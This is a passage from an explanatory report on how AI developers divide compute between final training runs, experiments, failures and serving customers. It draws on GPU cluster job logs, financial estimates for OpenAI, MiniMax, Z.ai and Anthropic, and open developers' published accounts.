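| Meta RSC-1, 2023–24 | About 16,000 | 256 GPUs or more | From 1.6% | Over 66% |
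| Meta RSC-1, 2023–24 | About 16,000 | About 4,000 GPUs | 25% | 12% |
| Meta RSC-2, 2023–24 | About 8,000 | 256 GPUs or more | From 3.2% | Over 52% |
| SAKURAONE, Dec 2024–Mar 2025 | 800 | 136 GPUs or more | From 17% | 73.3% |
| ASI, six months of 2025 | 155,410 | Largest generative-AI job | Over 1.3% | About 0.1% of capacity |

The change is clearest at a fixed threshold of 256 GPUs. No job on Philly was that big. Six years later, jobs above the threshold used more than half of the GPU time on both of Meta's clusters and nearly all of it on Kalos. The change was even larger when measured in computing work, because GPUs had become faster.

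Language models alone do not explain the rise from about 60% on Helios to 96% on Kalos. The two figures use different thresholds (8 GPUs for Helios and 256 for Kalos), and the clusters served different purposes. Meta's records are slightly newer than Acme's but show a much lower share at the same threshold, because Meta's researchers also used the machines for many other kinds of work.

The gap between Kalos and RSC-1 is even wider when job size is measured relative to the size of the cluster. Oak Ridge's 20% threshold would be about 3,200 GPUs on RSC-1, so the large-job share would be around 12%, or somewhat more if any jobs used between 3,200 and 4,000 GPUs. Frontier's large-job share in 2024 was 57.55%. On SAKURAONE, the threshold would be 20 nodes, so the share could be at most 73.3%.

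### Failed and cancelled jobs

Much of the GPU time in these logs went to jobs that did not run to completion.

| Trace | Completed | Cancelled by the user | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | 44.5% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| Acme | 20–30% | Over 60% | About 10% |
| SAKURAONE | At most 26.2% | 73.5% | 0.3% |

Hu and colleagues calculated that failed jobs took 9.3% of GPU time on Helios and over a third on Philly. Their Philly figure is about twice the one Jeon and colleagues report for the same months. Retries may explain the difference, because Philly's scheduler restarted failed jobs automatically. One job lasted about 60 days over three attempts, and the successful attempt took about 25 of them. An analyst can count all 60 days as completed or count the first two attempts as failures.

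Failed jobs are common but mostly short. On SAKURAONE, 16.9% of jobs failed and used 0.3% of GPU time, and on Acme about 40% of jobs failed and used about 10%. Most failures come from mistakes in programs or settings, which stop a job within minutes. Hardware faults are rarer but affect long jobs on many chips. In the Shanghai laboratory's failure records, infrastructure faults caused 11% of the failures, but the jobs that failed this way used 82% of the GPU time of all failed jobs.

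Cancelled jobs take so much time because users cancel large jobs most often. On Helios, users cancelled about 70% of jobs on 64 or more GPUs, and fewer than a quarter completed. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers seldom know in advance how many training steps a model needs, so they set a high maximum and stop the job when the model no longer improves. The scheduler records such a job as cancelled, even though it may have produced the model its developers wanted.

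Other cancellations do involve some wasted GPU time. Developers at the Shanghai laboratory also stopped pretraining jobs to change settings after the model's error rose suddenly. They then continued from an earlier checkpoint, discarding the work done since. Some jobs hung without an error message and held their GPUs until someone noticed. The status column does not distinguish any of these cases from a model that its developers abandoned. Jobs marked "completed" can also include work of little use. Jeon and colleagues estimate that Philly's completed jobs spent on average 62% of their GPU time on the last 0.1% of improvement.

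Failed jobs also use more GPU time than their failures waste. On RSC-1, hardware failures ended 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs had used 18.7% of GPU time. Most of that work survived in checkpoints. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta failed every 7.9 hours on average. With hourly checkpoints, such a job would lose about half an hour of work per failure, or around 6% of its time, plus the time it takes to restart.

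When a large job restarts, the scheduler can evict other people's jobs, which then lose work. One 1,024-GPU job at Meta restarted 35 times and caused 548 evictions. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that such evictions accounted for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures on RSC-1.

### Busy chips in large and small jobs

On SAKURAONE, large jobs kept their GPUs much busier than small ones did. Median GPU utilisation was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes, 23.4% for jobs on one node and 17.7% for jobs on two. Medians for the sizes in between ranged from 42.0% to 92.2%. Single-node jobs spent 69.2% of their GPU time below 20% utilisation, compared with 1.1% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes. Konishi and colleagues attribute the low readings to tasks such as preparing data and evaluating models, in which the GPUs often wait for ordinary processors or storage.

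A share weighted by how busy the GPUs were would therefore probably be higher than 73.3%. On the scientific machine Perlmutter, the same weighting would lower the largest jobs' share, because those jobs had low utilisation. The adjustment is also smaller than utilisation readings suggest, because a GPU can register as fully busy while much of it is idle. When SAKURAONE's engineers trained a 175-billion-parameter model as a benchmark, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) was only 36–41%, measured against the chip's 8-bit peak.

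Philly's large jobs also had low utilisation. The average was 52% for jobs on one GPU, 59% for jobs on eight and 40% for jobs on sixteen. Eight GPUs fitted in one server, but sixteen had to exchange data over the network. Utilisation fell further as the scheduler spread a job across more servers. Sixteen-GPU jobs averaged 43.7% on two servers and 28.6% on eight, where they also competed with other users' jobs. Using many chips need not lead to low utilisation, however. By 2023, the typical GPU on Acme showed 97–99% utilisation, and the Shanghai engineers had rewritten their training software to reduce the time GPUs spent waiting for each other.

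### Size without purpose

A scheduler must be told how many chips a job needs, but not what the job is for. PAI's scheduler had access only to the software containers in which programs ran, so its trace does not record whether a program was training a model or serving one. *OmniPilot* (2026), which describes a tool for choosing hardware to run language models, drew on a scheduler database of 500,000 jobs. The tool's developers could identify only 903 that appeared to run vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They could have learned more from the users' scripts but did not read them, to protect privacy.

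Analysts often have to guess a job's purpose from names. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) sorted a university cluster's jobs into training, inference and other work by searching the job descriptions for keywords. The Shanghai laboratory used job names and the division that submitted each job. Its "pretraining" label covers every pretraining job, whether or not the laboratory released the model, so the 94.0% on Kalos does not measure the share of final runs. That figure can be consistent with company accounts in which final runs are the smaller part.

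ASI's records are better, because users state whether a job is for development, training, offline inference or online inference. But the offline inference category includes both evaluating models and generating data, and the training category includes everything from small fine-tuning jobs to runs that train a model from scratch.

Job size is a poor guide to purpose, because a large piece of work can consist entirely of small jobs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Horizontally Fused Training Array*, examined two months of records from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Groups of similar single-GPU jobs used 46.2% of GPU-hours, while training spread over several GPUs used 24.0%. Many of the single-GPU jobs probably belonged to searches in which a researcher trains the same model repeatedly with different settings. A search with 300 settings can occupy as many GPUs as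 a 300-GPU training job, but it appears in the log as 300 single-GPU jobs. Project depth, the measure Simakov and colleagues used for scientific machines, would not reveal the search's size either, because the project's largest job uses one GPU.

University job logs can also record work other than AI development. In ten days of records in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, chemists and chemical engineers reserved 60.9% of the GPU time, and computer scientists reserved 4.9%.

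### The clusters without published logs

Owners choose which clusters to write about and often leave out the ones with the largest training runs. ASI's trace excludes the pretraining of Alibaba's biggest foundation models, which Li and colleagues say typically runs on dedicated clusters. Meta trained Llama 3 outside RSC-1 and RSC-2. The Shanghai study covers only the laboratory's two language-model clusters and omits those for serving customers, autonomous driving and scientific research. These omissions can make large jobs' share of a developer's computing power look smaller or larger than it is.

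The job logs are also limited in scale. RSC-1 is the largest cluster in the table with a published share for large jobs, and it has 16,000 A100s, a 2020 design. Reflection alone used about 10,500 GPUs for one reinforcement-learning campaign. Wongpanich and colleagues analyse a whole fleet, Google's TPUs, but they divide its time by how productively jobs used the chips, not by job size.

Leaving out some of a developer's clusters can greatly change the measured share of GPU time that goes to large jobs. Jobs on about 4,000 GPUs or more took 12% of GPU time on RSC-1. But Meta had also built two clusters of 24,000 GPUs each for generative AI. If one of them had been as fully occupied as RSC-1 and had spent the whole period on a single training run that used every chip, jobs of that size would have taken about 65% of GPU time on that cluster and RSC-1 combined.

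## What do company accounts imply about the share taken by final training runs?

Job logs record how many chips a job held, but seldom its purpose or whether the developer released the resulting model. Company accounts do not list jobs, but they can include a developer's total spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, combine such totals with estimates of what each released model cost to train. They estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

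### From FLOP to dollars

The denominator is what a company spent on R&D compute over a year. For the numerator, Denain and Wu list the models the company released in a one-year window that starts a quarter later, because companies pay for a model's training some months before they release it. They estimate how many FLOP each final training run took, including post-training. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they count the base model's training only once.

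The next step converts FLOP into money:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of useful operations one GPU performs in an hour. Suppose a final run took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on GPUs with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at an MFU of 25%. Each GPU performed about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations an hour, so the run needed about 3.4 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $6.7 million. If the developer spent $50 million on R&D compute that year and released nothing else, its final-run share was 13%.

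This example uses the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips, so Denain and Wu assume a lower MFU than Epoch AI usually does, 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. With this range and their hourly prices of $1.50 to $3.00, the example run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million.

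A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this uncertainty. It draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total cost, and repeats this 50,000 times to produce a range of totals. Within each draw, all of a company's models have the same price and the same MFU for a given kind of training, so errors in those two assumptions do not average out across models.

The MFU in the formula has to cover every hour the developer paid for, including hours lost to crashes and restarts. Beam's pretraining achieved 14% on that basis. At that MFU, the example run would cost $12 million instead of $6.7 million.

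### OpenAI in 2024

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of OpenAI's finances.

| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Reported cost | Epoch AI's figure for 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Research | $1 billion, amortised over "multiple years" | $2 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

The $1 billion for research was amortised, or spread over several years' accounts, so it was only the part that OpenAI charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion of R&D compute. The assumed schedule has a modest effect. A three-year schedule would raise R&D compute to $6 billion and lower the final-run share to 8%, while no amortisation would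 give $4 billion and 12%.

Most of the roughly $480 million in the numerator is for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI knew more about the cluster that trained it than about the FLOP used, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of GPUs by the length of the run and the hourly price. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate. It used the same range of hourly prices and assumed the run lasted 90 to 165 days. The geometric midpoints of these ranges multiply to about $390 million, or four-fifths of the total.

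OpenAI's other models were much cheaper to train. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $16 million to $80 million at an MFU of 35% and $2 per GPU-hour. The o-series reasoning models started from existing models, and Epoch AI assumed that their additional training took 1–30% of the compute used to train those base models.

The finding that final runs were a minority of OpenAI's R&D spending holds up well. Even if GPT-4.5's cluster size, duration and price were all at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of $5 billion.

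The spending figures are less certain. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. OpenAI was losing a lot of money, so it must have spent well over $4 billion, which is consistent with a compute bill of about $6 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would imply a plausible profit margin of about 50% on running its models. This check is better evidence for the size of the bill than for how much of it went to R&D.

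### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute in listing documents. They also publish most of their models, which makes the FLOP easier to estimate. The amounts for final runs in this table are the final-run shares multiplied by R&D spending.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | Jan–Dec 2024 | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | Jul 2024–Jun 2025 |
| Models released | Apr 2024–Mar 2025 | Jan–Dec 2025 | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 |
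| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs | About $480 million | About $32 million | About $27 million |
| Final-run share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on the estimated training cost of Hailuo 02, a video generation model. MiniMax did not disclose enough about the model for a good FLOP estimate, so Denain and Wu estimated its training cost at a median of $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models.

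Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Adding back $5 million for Hailuo 02 would raise it to 16%, and adding $51 million would raise it to 48%. Most of the apparent difference between MiniMax and the other two companies therefore depends on the estimated cost of one poorly documented model.

Denain and Wu point out that 12.2% is too low because they removed Hailuo's training from the numerator but could not remove its experiments from the denominator. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute matched its share of revenue, the figure for the rest of the company would be about 18%.

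Sources also disagree on MiniMax's denominator, its total spending on R&D compute. A separate spending breakdown by Epoch AI, which cites page numbers in the prospectus, lists $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu use $141 million for those nine months plus the last quarter of 2024. Both figures can be right only if the two sources define R&D compute differently. If the nine-month figure is correct and MiniMax spent at the same average rate in the last quarter of 2024, its final-run share would fall from 22.6% to about 17%.

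The same breakdown puts Z.ai's R&D compute spending at $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. Subtracting that from Denain and Wu's $216 million leaves only $33 million for the second half of 2024, so the spending would have had to grow more than fivefold between the two half-years. Growth that fast is possible, but it suggests that the two figures may not cover the same costs.

Z.ai's total is also incomplete because it covers fees to outside computing providers but not equipment that Z.ai owned and used for R&D. Denain and Wu think most of the work ran on outside providers' machines, but any missing spending would make the true final-run share lower than 12.3%.

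### The cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a separate, lower MFU assumption because it involves so much inference. Denain and Wu give a range of 5–20% in the main text of their article but 1–10% in the appendix.

The difference matters when a model has had a lot of reinforcement learning. Suppose the example model, which cost $6.7 million to pretrain, also had 3 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning. This stage costs $1.7 million at 10%, the geometric midpoint of the first range, and $5.3 million at about 3%, the midpoint of the second. The whole run therefore costs $8.4 million in the first case and $12.1 million in the second, for the same number of FLOP.

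The remaining assumptions have smaller or more predictable effects:

- **Price.** The assumed hourly price affects only the numerator, since the denominator is what the company really paid. If a company paid $3 per GPU-hour, an estimate at $2 would understate its final-run share by a third.
- **Number format.** MiniMax trained one model, MiniMax-M2, in 8-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for it, but the 8-bit peak that Epoch AI uses for the H100 in its chip estimates is 1.979 × 10¹⁵. With the higher peak and the same MFU, the estimated cost of training M2 would be about a quarter lower.
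- **Unlisted models.** The estimates leave out models that the companies sold directly to customers without a public release. Denain and Wu expect this to matter little. They think the companies either released their largest models or built the unlisted ones by adding a little training to models they had released.

None of this is likely to raise Z.ai's final runs above half of its R&D spending. MiniMax's share is less certain, and could be close to half if Hailuo 02 was expensive to train and MFU was low.

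### Shares of money and shares of FLOP

All three results are shares of spending. Denain and Wu expect final runs to take a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to have a lower MFU.

They do not estimate how much larger, but the answer depends on how many more useful operations final runs get from each dollar than other R&D work does. If final runs get twice as many, their share of FLOP would be 18% at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax. To account for half of the FLOP, final runs would have to get more than nine times as many at OpenAI and about seven times as many at Z.ai, but only 3.4 times as many at MiniMax.

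This correction is smaller if the final run has a long reinforcement-learning stage, because such a run has a low average MFU, which may be only slightly higher than that of experiments.

### Large runs that count as research

A developer with a low final-run share may still have spent much of its compute on very large runs rather than small experiments, because a very large run counts as other R&D if the company abandoned the model, kept it for internal use or released it after the window closed.

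OpenAI's final-run share for 2024 depends heavily on whether GPT-4.5 is counted. If OpenAI had trained the model but decided not to release it, the share would have been about 2% instead of 9.6%, even though the chips would have done the same work. Matching 2024 spending with models released in 2024 could have had the same effect. Epoch AI thinks the training run ended in September 2024, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-4.5 until February 2025, so that method would have left it out.

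OpenAI could have paid for eleven more runs of GPT-4.5's size with the $4.5 billion it spent on other R&D. It probably made far fewer, but the accounts are consistent with two or three. The share of R&D money spent on released models' final runs is therefore a minimum for the share spent on very large runs, provided that those final runs were large.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu also use the results to test their idea that rivals can save money by learning from the leader what works. Rivals can read publications, pick up rumours, study the leader's models or train on text those models produce. Just knowing that something is possible can also help. If so, rivals should need fewer experiments than the leader and use a larger share of their computing power for final runs.

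MiniMax fits the prediction: its final training runs took 22.6%, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. There is also evidence that MiniMax learned directly from a competitor, as Anthropic has accused it of a campaign to train on the output of Claude models, involving more than 13 million exchanges. Z.ai was also behind OpenAI, but its share was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with wide error margins, are not enough to settle the question.

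The test would be hard to interpret even with better data. A follower can save on the final run as well as on experiments, for example by training a smaller model on a leader's output, so its total costs might fall while its final-run share stays the same. A company that publishes nearly every large model it trains will also have a higher share than one that keeps several back, regardless of what either has learned from others. MiniMax's lead over Z.ai nearly disappears if Hailuo is excluded, though that comparison is somewhat unfair to MiniMax for the reason given earlier.

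### Anthropic's share-offering documents

Denain and Wu named the expected listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic as the best chance of more data. Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a US company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic's costs for compute and infrastructure divided as follows:

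| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The first two rows are Anthropic's own figures, and the other two are estimates by Tom's Hardware. The last row is the part of the bill that remains after subtracting the largest plausible cost of serving paying and free users. Paying customers therefore accounted for at most 27% of the bill in the first half of 2026, and all outside users together for at most 34%.

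Anthropic does not divide the remaining $5.93 billion between training and research, so the filing does not show what share went to final runs. The amount also includes Claude's use inside the company, from research to ordinary office work. If Anthropic's final-run share were between OpenAI's 9.6% and MiniMax's 22.6%, its final runs would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in those six months, but the figures do not show that it was. Epoch AI's method could produce an estimate of the share only with good estimates of the FLOP used to train each Claude model.

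Anthropic's October filing left several numbers blank, including third-quarter revenue and total purchase commitments. The company filled in most of them in an amendment on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The total for the first nine months was $18.8 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), so the company spent more in the third quarter than in the whole first half.

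The amendment also shows why money is becoming a worse measure of computing work. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of the third-quarter bill, on capacity rented under short-term commitments. It said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, but did not give the difference in price (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If a short-term chip-hour cost 50% more, that half of the bill would have bought only about 40% of the total chip-hours.

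Differences in the price of compute complicate any split of spending between R&D and customers. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and moves work between them, so a customer's request might run on expensive short-term capacity one day and cheaper long-term capacity the next. R&D and customer use could take equal chip-hours but have different costs, depending on how the company's accountants assign the more expensive chips. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own as that comes online. A change in the dollar split over the next few years could therefore reflect cheaper compute as well as a change in how the chips are used.

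A second amendment, on 10 November, raised the total of purchase commitments and leases to $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These commitments indicate how much computing power Anthropic will have, but the company can decide later how to use it.

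The filings also allow a check on the press reports behind the earlier estimates. Epoch AI's spending breakdown, which drew on reporting by The Information, put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, or $6.8 billion in total. The Wall Street Journal later reported a figure of $7.3 billion from Anthropic's draft prospectus, in a passage quoted by the blog thezvi. The earlier total was about 7% too low, an error much smaller than the uncertainty in the cost of final runs. This gives some reason to trust the similar reports about OpenAI's total, though not necessarily about how it was divided.

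### The split between R&D and customers

The same accounts give a rough comparison of how much compute each developer uses for R&D and how much it uses to serve customers.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference for users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of $16.3 billion | About half of $16.3 billion | About 50% |
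| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In an earlier article, Epoch AI used a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, which would be 55% of the eventual total. OpenAI's R&D compute therefore grew by well over half between 2024 and 2025, but its share of the total fell because inference grew much faster.

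Final runs do not seem to have grown with the R&D budget. OpenAI almost doubled its spending on R&D compute from 2024 to 2025, but the same article argues that the final run for GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If it also cost no more than GPT-4.5's $390 million, it accounted for at most about 4% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, compared with about 8% for GPT-4.5 in 2024. The 4% is not the full final-run share for 2025, because OpenAI released other models that year.

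At Anthropic, the R&D share appears to have risen instead, from at least 52% in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later. Both figures are minimums, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Over that year, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its cost of serving customers only slightly more than doubled. The company told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, so the low share used to serve them partly reflects how it chose to divide a limited supply.

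OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares are not strictly comparable, because they have accounted differently for the use of their models through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic pays for the compute that runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's services and includes it in its costs. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft products, so the table omits it. Epoch AI's chip estimates suggest that this compute could have been as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Including that much would lower OpenAI's 2025 R&D share from about 50% to 40%.

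These splits also go out of date quickly. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's has been tripling each year. At such rates, a developer has spent more on compute in the past 12 months than in all previous years combined, and an estimate for 2024 describes a much smaller company. OpenAI has delayed its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), so estimates of its split still depend on press reports and investor documents.

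## What have developers published about compute spent outside the final run?

The figures for how companies divide their compute depend on outsiders' estimates, but a few developers have published how much compute they themselves spent on experiments, failed runs and debugging. Nearly all are open projects, which release their models and often their data and code. In the accounts that cover experiments, final training runs make up 18% to 67% of the total. The range is wide partly because developers chose to count different things.

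### SmolLM3

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, gives the simplest account in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). It trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. The main run used 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours. Pretraining experiments took 69,120 GPU-hours, mid-training experiments took 46,080, and a restart and some debugging took another 46,080. This other work took 161,280 GPU-hours in total, 58% as much as the main run, so the main run accounted for 63% of the total.

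Hugging Face's table lists 15 days of pretraining experiments on 192 GPUs, but the text below it gives 20 days. With 20 days, the main run's share would be 60%.

Hugging Face restarted the run after the model had trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training on that many tokens takes a little under three days at the main run's speed, which is consistent with the three days on 384 GPUs that Hugging Face reports for this item. Individual ablations were much smaller. Hugging Face ran more than 100 in a total of 115,200 GPU-hours, so the average one used less than 0.5% of the main run's GPU-hours. Its standard test, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, takes about a day and a half on eight H100s.

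The account covers only pretraining, leaving out post-training and a later stage that prepared the model for longer texts. According to *SmolLM3*, Hugging Face's announcement of the model, the later stage used 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total, so omitting it matters little. Judging by the next case, omitting the post-training experiments could matter more.

### The OLMo models

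The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published two accounts of its OLMo language models. In the first, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) logged the power use of one server throughout each run and multiplied it by the number of servers. Final runs used 913 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and the 813 development runs used 459 MWh, so final runs accounted for 67% of the total.

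The 913 MWh includes about 84 MWh for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. If these models count as development, the final-run share drops to 60%.

The second account covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and reaches a very different result. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 1.49 million GPU-hours for final runs and 6.85 million for development, so the final-run share was 18%. They also give the split for each stage of training:

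| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 115,000 | 91.8% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82.2% |

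Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth in development's share of compute to the added stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Their figures support this for mid-training, where almost all the compute went to testing different data mixtures. Post-training explains much less of the growth, since development's share is still 79.5% without the last three stages. Even in pretraining alone, the share is 68.5%, far above the level in the 2025 study.

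Development's share also rose more than the 2026 paper reports. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues found that development used about half as much energy as final training, or a third of the total. The 2026 paper restates this as about 50% of total compute and reports a rise from that to 82.2%. As a share of energy, development rose from 33% to 81%.

One possible reason for the change is that the earlier experiments contributed to more models. The 2025 study covers seven released models, each with its own pretraining run, while Olmo 3 had only two pretraining runs. This is a guess, because neither paper shows which experiments contributed to which model.

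Final runs can be hard to distinguish from experiments. When fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model, the institute tried four learning rates (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model) at once, with 256 GPUs for each, and then merged two of the resulting models. The 2026 accounts list those two runs, of about 9,000 GPU-hours each, as final. The other two presumably count as development, although they used as many chips for as long and the team could not know beforehand which would turn out best.

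Development took 82.2% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPUs' energy, so a GPU-hour of the final run used only about 9% more energy than a GPU-hour of development. If energy is a fair guide to how hard the chips were working, switching from chip-hours to FLOP would not raise the final run's share by much. Energy is a rough guide, however, because GPUs that generate text in reinforcement learning draw nearly full power, although this work often has a low MFU.

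The institute also generated synthetic training data on Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, using 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues exclude these hours from the 82.2% because an hour on an AMD chip is not comparable to an hour on an H100. They estimate that each AMD processor drew a third as much power as an H100. If the data generation is included and everything is measured in energy, the final run's share falls to about 16%.

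Five months before this account, the institute published a much smaller figure. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) reported in *Olmo 3* that training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. They explained that this figure mostly reflects applying a finished recipe, which the team had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. At the same price, the 8.34 million GPU-hours in the later account would cost $16.7 million, excluding data generation. The later total also includes the smaller models, but their final runs took only about 260,000 GPU-hours.

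### Marin's open logs

Marin is an open research project that publishes its experiments as they happen. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), Marin's logs include the settings, code versions, datasets and results of every experiment.

Marin reports in a retrospective that its finished 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6.44 trillion tokens. Short attempts to fix an instability, which were discarded, used about 0.02 trillion more. The team also discarded a closing stage of 1.07 trillion tokens after finding that questions from a mathematics test had leaked into the training data and that the data was poorly shuffled. The model stayed about the same size throughout, so tokens are a reasonable stand-in for FLOP. By this measure, the discarded work used about 17% as much compute as the finished model.

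When training became unstable halfway through, after 2.68 trillion tokens, the team changed the model's architecture but kept most of what the model had learned. If the team had restarted from scratch, those tokens would have counted as waste, and the finished model's share of all the tokens would have been 63% instead of 85%.

The 17% does not include separate experiments. Anyone can look these up, but adding them together requires deciding which ones belong to the model. For example, *Pre-training under infinite compute* is a public log of about 2,000 runs on Marin to study how to train models when text is scarce. These runs could count as development of a future Marin model or as general science.

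### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covered

The most widely quoted training cost of recent years covers only a final run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek sets it out in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
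| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not a record of what DeepSeek paid. DeepSeek also states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". That earlier work includes the development of DeepSeek-V2, the source of the model's two main architectural features, and of a DeepSeek model from the R1 series, whose reasoning was used in post-training.

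DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hour figure is plausible. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing that in 2.66 million GPU-hours requires a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of about 35% against the H800's 16-bit peak, or 17% against the 8-bit peak. For comparison, Olmo 3's pretraining reached 41–43% in 16-bit arithmetic.

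DeepSeek's wording may have encouraged misunderstanding. In its report's summary, DeepSeek says the model's "full training" required 2.788 million GPU-hours, where "full" means every stage of the final run. It states only in the introduction that this figure excludes earlier research. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million for DeepSeek-V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and calls DeepSeek cost-efficient, without establishing that the two amounts cover the same things. If GPT-4o's final run cost $16 million, the low end of the range that Epoch AI's estimate implies, it cost only about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

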